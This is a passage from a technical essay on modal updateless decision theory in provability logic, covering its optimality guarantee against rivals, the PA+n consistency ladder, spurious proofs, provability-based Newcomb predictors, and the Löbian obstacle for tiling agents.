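Steps 1 and 2 use extensionality, step 3 uses the order of the search, and step 4 uses soundness. The first two steps need GL to *prove* the problem extensional, because their argument takes place inside PA+φ, where a fact about P that is true but has no proof can't be used.

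Step 2 is less circular than it may look, because the proof in PA+φ only has to show what follows *if* modal UDT takes action r. That requires the definition of P and the fact about action r, but nothing about the agent's inner workings. Proving what modal UDT actually does would require analyzing the very search that is under way. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, and it uses the fixed-point theorem only to ensure that A and U exist.

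Step 4 also explains why spurious proofs do no harm here. The agent may find a proof about an action it doesn't take, whose premise is therefore false. But it acts on the proof at which it stops, and that proof is about the action it does take, so the premise is true. If PA+φ proved that modal UDT will not take some action, the search would stop at a proof for the best outcome, for the same reason as with the chicken rule, and by soundness the agent would get that outcome. So whenever modal UDT doesn't get the best outcome, PA+φ cannot rule out any of its actions.

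### The rival drops out

The proof uses the rival only in step 1, to establish one line of the payoff table, that action r yields outcome s. It doesn't matter how the rival chose r. It might have used causal decision theory, a long calculation or no reasoning at all.

We can therefore restate the guarantee without mentioning rivals. Modal UDT with PA+φ does at least as well as the best line of the payoff table that PA+φ can prove. This is equivalent to the original version, because if PA+φ proves the action and outcome of a complicated theory T, then by step 1 it proves the corresponding line of the table, and hence the action and outcome of the simple agent that always takes T's action. So the simple agents c(1), ..., c(m) are the only rivals we need to consider. If PA+φ can prove the actions and outcomes of several rivals, modal UDT does at least as well as the most successful of them.

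The existence theorem now follows. Let r be one of the best actions in the problem and let φ be the payoff table. PA+φ proves that c(r) takes action r, since this is a tautology, and it proves the outcome, since the outcome is part of φ. By the matching guarantee, modal UDT gets an outcome at least as good, and no better outcome is available. The proof needs only the table's line for action r.

The theorem also implies a limit on what formal systems can prove. On its own evil problem, modal UDT with PA+φ gets only the second-best outcome. If PA+φ could prove both what some winning rival does and that this rival gets the best outcome, the theorem would guarantee modal UDT the best outcome too, contradicting how the problem was constructed. So for every true φ and every winning rival, PA+φ fails to prove at least one of these facts, as we saw for plain PA with the constant rival and the contrary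 rival.

The restated version shows that the agent needs little from a rival, but a rival may still be the source of its information. An axiom about what another theory does and gets can let PA+φ prove a line of the table that would be hard to establish by analyzing the problem directly. Christiano's suggestion was about this kind of case, in which the agent can use the result of someone else's thinking.

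### Five dollars or ten

A small problem shows the guarantee at work and also shows how much depends on the proof system. There are two actions:

- Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 otherwise.
- Action 2 pays $5.

PA is consistent, so action 1 pays $10 and is the better choice. The formulas for the outcomes, from best to worst, are P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥ ($10), P₂ = a₂ ($5), and P₃ = a₁ ∧ □⊥ ($0). No action variable is inside a box, so the problem is provably extensional.

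Modal UDT with plain PA first checks whether action 1 provably leads to $10, then whether action 2 does, and then the same for $5. The last of these four checks always succeeds, because taking action 2 and getting $5 are the same formula. The search therefore never gets as far as the $0. In the table, "1 → $10" stands for the formula □(A₁ → U₁), and so on:

| Level | Is PA consistent? | 1 → $10 | 2 → $10 | 1 → $5 | 2 → $5 | Action | Payoff |
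|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | true | true | true | true | 1 | $0 |
| 1 | yes | false | true | false | true | 2 | $5 |
| 2 and up | yes | false | false | false | true | 2 | $5 |

At level 0 every statement of the form □φ is true, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1. But action 1 pays nothing when □⊥ is true, which happens only at level 0. Because action 1 paid nothing there, the first check fails at level 1. The second check succeeds at level 1 because "if action 2, then $10" was true at level 0, where the agent did not take action 2. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets $5. From level 2 on, the second check also fails, and only the last one succeeds.

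Finitely many rows are enough to establish the last line. If all the boxes have the same values at two neighbouring levels, everything else does too, so no box can change at the next level or any later one. Here, the boxes have the same values at levels 2 and 3. *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) uses the same kind of table to solve Gödel's sentence p ↔ ¬□p. The formula has only one box, and its table settles at level 1.

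So modal UDT with PA takes the $5. Whether this is consistent with the matching guarantee depends on what PA can prove about the two constant rivals:

| Level | Always takes action 1 | Always takes action 2 | Modal UDT with PA | Modal UDT with PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| 2 and up | $10 | $5 | $5 | $10 |

The rival that always takes action 2 gets $5 at every level. PA therefore proves both its action and its payoff, so modal UDT must get at least $5. The rival that always takes action 1 gets $10, but it gets $0 at level 0, so PA can prove its action but not its payoff. The guarantee doesn't apply to this rival, and modal UDT gets only $5, half as much.

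PA+1 can prove that action 1 pays $10, so the first check now succeeds at every level and modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 1. In this problem, the axiom ¬□⊥ is also equivalent to the payoff table from the existence theorem, because the table's entry for action 1 is equivalent to ¬□⊥ and its entry for action 2 is ⊤. A strong enough consistency axiom can always replace the table.

In the top row, level 0, modal UDT with PA gets $0 while the rival that always takes action 2 gets $5. So the statement "modal UDT does at least as well as this rival" fails at level 0, and PA cannot prove it, although it is true. We should expect this, because step 4 relies on the soundness of the agent's proof system, and PA cannot prove its own soundness.

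### Did the agent choose wrongly?

The example also shows how much the result depends on comparing different agents. According to the first table, modal UDT with PA takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets $0. The formula A₁ → U₃ therefore holds at every level, so PA proves that if modal UDT takes action 1, it gets $0. In reality, action 1 pays $10. The proof is spurious, but it doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the search stops at $5, before reaching proofs about $0.

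It does mislead anyone who uses such proofs to judge the agent afterwards. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein proposes that action i "leads to" outcome j, for a given agent in a given universe, if GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove that the agent refrains from action i. The second condition is meant to exclude the crudest spurious proofs. Fallenstein shows that if every action leads to some outcome in this sense, modal UDT always takes one of the best actions, and calls the result "rather trivial".

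Our example satisfies the condition. Action 2 leads to $5. Action 1 leads to $0, because PA proves the implication and cannot prove that the agent refrains from action 1, since the agent takes that action at level 0. By this standard the agent has chosen perfectly, yet the problem is fair and another agent that takes action 1 gets $10. Comparing the agent with other agents gives a more sensible verdict here, which is some reason to use that comparison in the theorem.

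### What each assumption is for

Reversing the condition in the example shows why soundness matters. Let action 1 pay $10 if PA is *in*consistent and $0 otherwise, and let action 2 pay $5 as before. Now give modal UDT the false axiom □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction. The resulting system is consistent, as we saw earlier, so the agent won't derive a contradiction that could alert it to the error. It proves that action 1 leads to $10, takes action 1 and gets nothing. The rival that always takes action 2 gets $5, and the agent's system proves this too. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof still hold, but the last step fails because the agent acted on a false theorem.

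The agent cannot check whether its axiom φ is true. Whoever builds the agent has to choose a true φ, and the theorem gives no guarantee if φ is false. Moving to stronger systems is therefore riskier, since each added axiom could be false.

Because the problem is extensional, modal UDT would get the same payoff as the rival from the same action. If the payoff also depended on how an agent arrives at its action, for instance if the universe rewarded only agents whose action PA can prove, the rival's success would be no evidence about what modal UDT would get from that action. The guarantee does fail for some problems of this kind.

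The order of the search matters only because it makes the agent act on the best outcome it can prove. The agent with the Löb problem went wrong because it gave priority to a proof of a bad outcome. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes a version that first collects every provable statement of the form "action i leads to outcome j" and then picks the action with the best outcome. Step 3 also works for this version, since Aᵣ → Uₛ will be in the collection and the agent will act either on it or on a statement whose outcome is at least as good.

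According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein checked that the guarantee should also hold for a version of modal UDT that restores the explicit chicken rule, by which the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. The reason can be reconstructed from Slepnev's 2011 agent. In both cases, the rule ensures that a sound proof system proves at most one outcome for each action, so the agent can compare these outcomes and take the best. But the 2011 agent gave up if it found no payoff for some action, whereas this argument needs an agent that ignores such an action and chooses among the others.

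### What the guarantee leaves out

Modal UDT need not beat the rival. The PA version gets the same $5 as the agent that always takes action 2. A tie is the best possible result when the rival already gets the best outcome, but the theorem also allows ties in other cases, including ones where both agents do badly. If the only line of the payoff table that PA+φ can prove gives a poor outcome, then that outcome satisfies the guarantee.

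Nor does the theorem cover rivals about which PA+φ can prove only one of the two facts. Sometimes this leaves nothing at all. Suppose that action 1 wins if PA is consistent, that action 2 wins if PA is inconsistent, and that every other combination loses. PA cannot prove what either action yields, so the guarantee for modal UDT with PA is empty. The levels show what the agent does:

| Level | Action | Result |
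|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | loses |
| 1 | 2 | loses |
| 2 | 1 | wins |
| 3 and up | 2 | loses |

In reality, then, the agent takes action 2 and loses, although the rule "always take action 1" would have won. The agent takes action 2 only at level 1 and from level 3 on, and PA is consistent at all those levels, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 2, it loses. The search finds no proof that either action wins or that action 1 loses, so it goes on to find the proof that action 2 loses, and the agent takes action 2. An agent that takes the best outcome it can prove will take the worst outcome if that is the only one it can prove. With PA+1, the agent proves right away that action 1 wins, and takes it.

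The theorem's condition is sufficient for matching a rival, but not necessary. For example, PA cannot prove what modal UDT with PA does in the $5 and $10 problem, because the agent's action is different at level 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the agent as a rival to itself, even though the agent does as well as itself. An agent may also match other rivals by luck.

Finally, the guarantee does not account for how hard the proofs are to find. PA+φ must prove the rival's action and outcome, but even the shortest proof may be too long to write down. Modal UDT has an oracle or a decision procedure for provability, so the length of a proof makes no difference to it. Nor can the theorem simply subtract a penalty for computing time from the payoff. Two agents could then take the same action and receive different payoffs, so the problem would no longer be fair in the sense that the theorem's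 proof requires.

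## How strong must the proof system be?

The existence theorem uses a special axiom for each problem, and the matching guarantee needs a system that can prove a particular rival's action and outcome. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that consistency axioms can serve both purposes. For any fair modal problem and any modal rival, some system in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on is strong enough.

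### One ladder for every problem

PA+n is PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥. Barasz and colleagues build the same systems one step at a time, defining PA+(n+1) as PA with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. The two definitions agree because PA+n proves a contradiction exactly when PA proves □ⁿ⊥. The statement "PA+n is inconsistent" is therefore □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, and its negation is the extra axiom of PA+(n+1). Each system also proves everything the lower systems prove, since □ⁿ⊥ implies □ⁿ⁺¹⊥.

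The simplification works because, for every closed formula, there is some n such that PA+n proves either the formula or its negation. The value of a closed formula settles at some world level N, and the settled value is correct. The levels below N don't affect what PA+N proves, so PA+N proves the formula if the settled value is "true" and its negation if the settled value is "false".

A normal form leads to the same result. As *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) notes, every formula of GL without variables is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not". If the longest string of boxes in the combination has length N, the axiom ¬□ᴺ⊥ makes every piece false, and an ordinary truth table then gives the truth value of the whole formula. People working on modal UDT first knew the fact as a folk theorem, with a proof in an unpublished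 draft, but it was already in George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability*.

"The rival takes action r and gets outcome s" is a closed formula. If it is true, PA+n proves it for some n. By the matching guarantee, modal UDT with that PA+n then does at least as well as the rival. A problem's payoff table is also a closed formula, so for a large enough n, modal UDT with PA+n gets the best available outcome.

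Suppose the definitions of the problem and the rival contain c different boxed formulas. Each box changes at most once, so at most c changes can occur. All changes stop as soon as two neighbouring levels agree, so every box has settled by level c. PA+c is therefore always enough, though PA+n is often enough for a smaller n. *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) uses the same count to limit the depth of the models one has to consider, and takes the limit from the completeness proof in Boolos's book.

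### Winning on the evil problem

The evil problem for modal UDT with plain PA is a good test. It has two actions and two outcomes. Modal UDT with PA takes action 1 and gets the worse outcome, while an agent that took action 2 would get the better one. Modal UDT's search with PA involves four boxed formulas, one for each action-outcome pair, so PA+4 is strong enough to settle everything about this problem.

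In fact PA+2 is enough. As we saw, it proves that the rival that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome, so modal UDT with PA+2 gets it as well. PA+1 doesn't prove this, because the rival gets only the second-best outcome at level 1. The guarantee therefore promises nothing better than second-best to modal UDT with PA+1. Yet that agent wins too:

| Level | Modal UDT with PA | Always takes action 2 | Modal UDT with PA+1 | Modal UDT with PA+2 |
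|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, second best | action 2, best | action 1, second best | action 1, second best |
| 1 | action 2, second best | action 2, second best | action 1, best | action 1, best |
| 2 | action 1, second best | action 2, best | action 1, second best | action 1, second best |
| 3 and up | action 1, second best | action 2, best | action 2, best | action 2, best |

In the column for PA+1, the agent's search at level k succeeds for a statement if the statement holds at levels 1 to k − 1, because level 0 does not count for PA+1.

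- At levels 0 and 1 there is nothing to look at, so the very first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1. At level 1 this differs from what the PA version does, and the agent gets the best outcome.
- At level 2 the search depends only on level 1, where action 1 did lead to the best outcome. The agent takes action 1 again, but the PA version now takes action 1 as well, so the outcome is second best.
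- At level 3 the first check fails because of what happened at level 2. The next check is whether action 2 leads to the best outcome. The agent took action 1 at both earlier levels, so the statement holds at both for lack of a true premise. The agent takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.
- From level 4 on, the same check keeps succeeding, now with a real case of action 2 leading to the best outcome behind it.

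So PA+1 proves "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome" about this agent, although it can't prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome for everyone. The two statements differ at level 1, where action 2 would have been the wrong choice but the agent happens not to take it. The proof is partly spurious, but it still leads the agent to the right action.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and this is a better example of that than an agent that merely ties with itself. The PA+1 version does as well as a rival whose success its system can't prove, and it takes the same action as the PA+2 version at every level. We can predict the PA+2 version's result from the matching guarantee, but we had to work out the table to find the PA+1 version's result.

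Even PA+2 doesn't prove that the PA+2 version wins, because at level 2 that version gets the second-best outcome. Proving that it wins requires PA+3.

### No system is strong enough for every problem

Luck of this kind runs out quickly. Let S be any sound proof system that contains PA and whose axioms a program can recognise, and give modal UDT the system S. Now offer it this choice:

- Action 1 pays $10 if S is consistent and $0 otherwise.
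- Action 2 pays $5.

S is sound and therefore consistent, so action 1 really pays $10. But the agent takes the $5, for the following reason.

1. Suppose S proved "if I take action 1, I get $10". By the definition of the problem, S would then prove "if I take action 1, S is consistent".
2. S also proves "if S is inconsistent, I take action 1". An inconsistent system proves everything, so the agent's first check would succeed.
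3. Putting these together, S would prove that if S is inconsistent, it is consistent. That amounts to a proof in S that S is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S has no such proof. The first check therefore fails.

The checks for "action 2 leads to $10" and "action 1 leads to $5" also fail, because each would need a proof that the agent doesn't take that action, and the chicken-rule effect rules out such proofs. Only the trivial proof that action 2 leads to $5 remains.

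Gödel's theorem covers every such S. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, verified it in the proof checker Lean for every consistent theory of arithmetic that has recognisable axioms and contains a certain fragment of PA. With S = PA, the choice above is the $5 and $10 problem of the previous section. With S = PA+n, an agent that uses PA+n gets $5, and one that uses PA+(n+1) gets $10.

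Adopting all the consistency axioms at once gives the system PA+ω, which proves every true closed formula of GL. Modal UDT with PA+ω therefore gets the best outcome on every provably extensional modal problem, since the proof of the matching guarantee works for it too. This doesn't conflict with the theorem about evil problems, which concerns modal decision theories. "PA+ω proves X" means that *for some n*, PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → X, and no single modal formula expresses that, so the new agent is not a modal decision theory. But a universe that can refer to PA+ω can still defeat this agent. If we take S = PA+ω in the problem above, the agent gets $5. Barasz and colleagues use the consistency of PA+ω as their example of a statement that none of the systems PA+n can decide.

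A similar limit appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a family of players called WaitFairBot. WaitFairBot with parameter K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Up to level K it defects, like DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, as a sensible player should, always does so above some level n. If K is larger than n, the agent is defecting against WaitFairBot by level K, because nothing at the lower levels distinguishes WaitFairBot from DefectBot. PA+K then can't prove that the agent cooperates, and both players defect from there on. This game isn't fair in the sense of the theorem, because WaitFairBot reacts to what PA+K can prove about its opponent. But each modal agent can use proof systems only up to some finite level, and K can always be set higher than that.

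### Who picks n?

If the builder of an agent knows the problem and the rival, they can find n mechanically by filling in the table until the boxes stop changing. But the finished table also gives the payoff of every action, so the builder could program the agent to take the best one. If the builder has to fix n before seeing the problem, the agent fails on the choice between $5 and $10 with S = PA+n.

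A useful compromise is to limit the size of the problems. PA+c gives modal UDT the best outcome on every provably extensional problem that contains at most c different boxed formulas. The builder can choose c without knowing which of these problems the agent will face. A problem that defeats the agent must be larger. In the $5 and $10 problem for PA+c, for example, the formula □ᶜ⁺¹⊥ alone contains c + 1 boxed formulas. The number of boxes is only a rough stand-in for the thinking time in Christiano's argument about evil problems, but one can count it.

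The builder also needs the axioms to be true, because a false one voids the guarantee. This is less of a worry for the axioms on the ladder than for axioms in general, because the proof of the guarantee already assumes that PA is sound, and if PA is sound, every axiom on the ladder is true. A sound PA doesn't prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. PA therefore doesn't prove □⊥ either, so □□⊥ is false, and so on for any number of boxes. Someone who accepts the guarantee for PA therefore needs no new assumption to move to PA+100.

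A false consistency axiom would also be easier to detect than other false axioms. If ¬□ⁿ⊥ were false, there would be an actual proof of a contradiction in PA+(n−1). PA can verify any such proof, so PA+n would be inconsistent, and a long enough search would find the contradiction. The false axiom □⊥ from the previous section is harder to detect, because it is false only if a certain proof doesn't exist, and no finite search can establish that.

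An agent using PA+n can prove that each system below it on the ladder is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem it still can't prove that PA+n is. The builder can't fix this by adding the principle "whatever this system proves is true". The system would then prove "if X is provable here, X is true" for every statement X, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every X, including false ones.

### Rivals that search for proofs

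A rival that always takes the same action is easy to predict. Predicting a rival that searches for proofs itself is harder, and how hard depends on whether its search succeeds.

If the rival finds a proof and acts on it, a modest system such as PA can usually confirm this, because the proof is a finite text that PA can check. This holds even if the rival's system is odd. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot that searches in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with a FairBot that searches in PA+1. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is enough to prove that both players cooperate.

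If the rival acts because it *found no proof*, the predictor has to know that no proof exists. That takes an assumption about the rival's system. FairBot, for instance, defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and as we saw, it takes PA+1 to establish that. Barasz and colleagues build this into a player called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two conditions hold:

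1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit players that cooperate with everyone, while it still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both conditions, it could no longer cooperate with itself, because PA can't prove that a PrudentBot will defect against DefectBot. Using a stronger system than PA+1 in the second condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more players without making it exploitable. PrudentBot's own defections are harder to prove. When it faces a player that cooperates with everyone, its search in PA+1 fails, and Barasz and colleagues use PA+2 to show that it defects.

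A proof system one step stronger than the rival's is not always enough. In Newcomb's problem with all four outcomes on the list, modal UDT uses only PA, but PA+1 can't predict it, because the agent takes both boxes at level 1. The agent reaches its final choice after two failed checks, and ruling out a second spurious proof requires a system one step stronger still. The universe can also make the agent harder to predict. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a universe that consults PA+100 about the agent. In that universe, PA+100 fails to predict a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger system after each failed search, even though that version never uses a system as strong as PA+100.

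An agent may be able to prove which action its rival takes but not what that action pays. Suppose modal UDT with PA faces the first $5 and $10 problem, in which action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent, and the rival is modal UDT with PA+1. The rival takes action 1 at every level, so PA proves which action it takes. PA also proves that the rival has a proof in PA+1 that action 1 leads to $10. But PA can't prove that action 1 does lead to $10, because that would require inferring that the statement is true from the fact that PA+1 proves it, and PA doesn't support that inference.

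### Trusting a reasoner in general

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) examines the step from "the rival has proved X" to "X is true". They study an agent that may build a successor or rewrite itself, and ask when it will approve a successor much like itself. They call such agents "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

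The difficulty appears in a simple model. The parent takes an action only if its system S proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same S. The parent can't list everything the successor will do, particularly if the successor is more capable. It can only argue in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
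2. If S proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The parent knows the first line from the successor's design. The second line has the form □X → X, where □ now means provability in S. By Löb's theorem, S proves □X → X only if it also proves X. To use the line for an action, the parent would therefore already need a proof that the action is safe, but the point of building a successor was to avoid working everything out beforehand. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also affects the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the new version is better.

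The ladder offers a partial solution. PA+n proves that PA+(n−1) is consistent. For safety claims of the form "at no step does anything go wrong", the parent needs only consistency, because if something did go wrong, PA could prove it, and a consistent system containing PA couldn't prove the opposite. A parent with PA+n can therefore approve a successor that uses PA+(n−1). That successor can approve one with PA+(n−2), and after n generations the line reaches PA and stops. Each generation has to be logically weaker than its parent, the opposite of what one would want from a series of improvements.

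One response is to give up proof as the standard of trust. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents approve their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to supply such a result for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another, relative to a particular set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to make any of them to the other agent, given the chance. This definition covers an agent's attitude to its own later decisions, and is also meant for people who must decide whether to rely on an AI system.

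Demski and colleagues' easiest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every observation it might make. Some actions rewire the agent so that it will act differently later. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on outward behaviour, a condition much like extensionality. A policy that rewires the agent is then worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without rewiring, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself. They admit that this has little to do with trust. A single calculation fixes every decision in advance, so no part of the agent has to rely on another part whose choices it doesn't know.

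They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, which is that the trusting agent may be unable to predict what the trusted one will do. They therefore turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, although green both times would be better. It would then have a good reason to rewire itself, so the theorem has to assume such traps away. With that assumption and some others, the argument runs roughly as follows:

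1. Rewiring itself now, so that it will take a certain action later, is worth as much to the agent as an ordinary action now together with the same later action.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of an ordinary action now and some action later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later action to its own later judgment.
4. The agent already knows that it will use that judgment later. So the best ordinary action available now is worth at least as much as rewiring.

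The third step assumes a great deal, even though the agent never needs to know *which* action it will take later. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The argument also needs expectations about expectations, and a probability distribution can represent itself only within limits. Each modification the argument allows may change the response to only one observation and may not trigger further modifications. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches.

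The third step expresses the agent's confidence in an expected-utility judgment it hasn't yet made, as □X → X was supposed to express confidence in its proofs. Löb's theorem rules out a general principle of that kind for proof-based agents. Here the agent can hold one, but the result here assumes this confidence and doesn't explain how an agent with limited computing power would acquire it.

A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work on tiling, would prioritize research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a top layer of the system that never changes, because the obstacle makes everything so much harder. The reader still thought the obstacle important for systems that rewrite themselves all the way to superintelligence.

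The matching guarantee applies in this simpler setting, where the agent's proof system stays fixed and the agent never has to accept a rival's conclusions in general. The agent only needs to prove the rival's action and payoff on one problem, which may be much easier than proving that the rival's methods are reliable. Take the $5 and $10 problem in which action 1 pays if PA is consistent, and let the rival be modal UDT with PA+50. PA+1 can't prove the rival's axiom ¬□⁵⁰⊥, so it can't prove that the rival's system is sound. But the rival takes action 1 at every level and gets $10 from level 1 on, so PA+1 proves both its action and its payoff. Modal UDT with PA+1 therefore gets $10 too.

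If action 1 pays only when PA+1 is consistent, the same rival still gets $10, but modal UDT with PA+1 now gets $5. To do as well as the rival on every such problem, the weaker agent would have to believe everything PA+50 proves. PA+50 proves its own axiom, so the agent would have to adopt that axiom too.

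## Where does the guarantee fail?

On a provably fair problem, modal UDT can always make up for a weak proof system by moving to a stronger one. This can fail when the payoff depends on what is *provable* about the agent. Patrick LaVictoire, who worked out the simplest example with Marcello Herreshoff, found a pair of small universes such that no modal decision theory can succeed in both.

### Rewards for being predictable

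Each universe has two actions and two outcomes, good and bad:

- In universe 1, the agent gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that it takes action 1. The formula for the good outcome is □a₁.
- In universe 2, the agent gets the good outcome exactly when PA proves that it takes action 2. The formula is □a₂.

Either universe is easy on its own. A program that always takes action 1 wins in universe 1, because PA can prove what it does, and a program that always takes action 2 wins in universe 2. But no modal decision theory T wins in both:

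1. T refers to its universe only inside boxes. At level 0 every box is true, whatever it contains, so T takes the same action at level 0 in both universes.
2. To win in universe 1, T must provably take action 1 there. PA proves only formulas that hold at every level, so T must take action 1 at level 0.
3. To win in universe 2, T must take action 2 at level 0, for the same reason.
4. T can't do both.

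Modal UDT takes action 1 at level 0 in every universe, because its first check always succeeds there. It therefore loses in universe 2, and no extra axiom can change that. With plain PA, it does the following:

| Level | □a₂ | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 | good |
| 1 | false | 1 | bad |
| 2 and up | false | 2 | bad |

In reality, modal UDT takes action 2, the action universe 2 is meant to reward, and still gets the bad outcome. The program that always takes action 2 gets the good outcome. PA proves both what this rival does and what it gets, so every condition of the matching guarantee holds except fairness, and the conclusion is false. The proof of the guarantee fails at its second step, which assumes that an action that worked for the rival would also work for modal UDT.

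LaVictoire's result depends on a modal agent having only limited information about its universe. An ordinary program could compare the universe's source code with two stored texts and take action 1 or action 2 accordingly. PA can check that computation, so the program would win in both universes. But it would fail if someone wrote the same universe in different code, like earlier Prisoner's Dilemma players that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves.

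### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

The same thing can happen in a more familiar setting. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't run the agent, but fills the second box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes only that box. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had worked out on a whiteboard what modal UDT does here. Their program for modal agents gave a different answer, and when they went back over their proof they found a mistake. According to the program, modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. The levels show why:

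| Level | Is one-boxing provable? | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | yes | both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | no | both boxes | $1,000 |
| 3 | no | one box | $0 |
| 4 and up | no | default | $0 or $1,000 |

By level 4, each action has led to two different payoffs at lower levels. No statement of the form "this action leads to that payoff" holds at every lower level, so every check fails and the agent takes its default action. It finds the box empty if its default is to take one box, and gets $1,000 if its default is to take both. A program that always takes one box gets the million, and PA can prove that it does.

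This is a much worse result than in the original Newcomb's problem, where modal UDT got the million. In both versions the agent takes one box if that is its default. The original predictor learns this by running the agent, but the new one needs a proof in PA, which the agent's behaviour at levels 1 and 2 rules out.

### Stronger predictors

We might expect a predictor with a stronger proof system to cause less trouble, since it can predict more agents. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggested that LaVictoire's result no longer holds if the two universes search for proofs in PA+100, because an agent could do one thing if its own proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter thought that with N actions and one universe rewarding each, some decision theory wins in every universe exactly when the predictors use PA+(N−1) or something stronger.

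The comment contains no proof, and the claim fails for LaVictoire's universes as they stand. At levels 0 to 100, the axiom of PA+100 excludes every lower level, so a predictor that uses PA+100 "proves" everything and both universes yield the good outcome. A modal agent learns about its universe only through such outcomes, so it takes the same action in both universes at level 100. PA+100 doesn't exclude level 100, so the original argument applies with level 100 in place of level 0.

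The suggestion does work for two actions if the universes differ in a way the agent can prove. Suppose universe 1 pays $10 or $0 and universe 2 pays $11 or $1. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that the payoff is $10 or $0, and otherwise takes action 2. In universe 1 this proof exists, so the agent takes action 1 at every level. In universe 2 it takes action 1 only at level 0, where everything counts as provable, and action 2 from level 1 on. PA+1 can prove that the agent takes action 2 in universe 2, but PA can't. So the agent wins in both universes if the predictors use PA+1, but loses in universe 2 if they use PA.

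The post itself deals with a more capable agent. *Escalating modal UDT* moves to the next system on the ladder after each failed search, so its later searches can use the fact that the earlier ones found nothing. LaVictoire had conjectured that such an agent does well if the predictor uses a system stronger than any the agent reaches, and if the payoff depends in a simple way on the agent's action and the predictions. The predictor would then always be right, and the agent would choose the best action given a correct predictor. The post refutes each half of this with its own universe. In both universes, action 2 pays $5. They differ in what action 1 pays:

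| | If PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| First universe | $10 | $0 |
| Second universe | $0 | $10 |

In the first universe the agent takes action 2, but PA+100 can't prove it. Up to level 100 the predictor "proves" that the agent takes action 2, so action 1 pays $10 there and the agent takes it. The agent still takes action 1 at levels 100 and 101, and switches to action 2 from level 102 on. PA+100 is far stronger than any system the agent uses, but it can't predict the agent's behaviour because that behaviour depends on PA+100 itself.

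In the second universe the prediction is correct, but the agent does badly. Action 1 pays nothing up to level 100, so the agent can't prove that it leads to $10. The next two searches also fail. The fourth finds the trivial proof that action 2 leads to $5, so the agent takes action 2 and gets $5. A program that always takes action 1 gets $10, because PA+100 is sound and so doesn't prove that this program takes action 2.

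This example is weaker evidence against the matching guarantee than LaVictoire's second universe. The constant program gets its $10 only if PA+100 is consistent, and proving that takes PA+101. The escalating agent never gets beyond PA+4, so it couldn't have proved the rival's payoff, and the guarantee wouldn't have applied even on a fair problem. A version of modal UDT that uses PA+101 from the start takes action 1 and gets the $10. Escalation doesn't help here because the agent gains only one step of strength per failed search and stops at its first success, however low the payoff.

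To get a predictor that is always right about modal UDT, the post suggests adding to PA every true statement of the form "no number has this property", where a computer can check the property for any given number. These include every true statement that a certain proof doesn't exist, which a predictor needs to know that the agent's searches fail. No program can list all these axioms, so such a predictor would need an oracle.

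### When valid proofs mislead the agent

Proofs can also mislead an agent in a universe that pays a fixed amount for each action. The program described earlier takes $5 instead of $10 because it gives priority to a proof that the better action pays nothing. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that a more reasonable agent can make the same mistake if someone else supplies the proofs.

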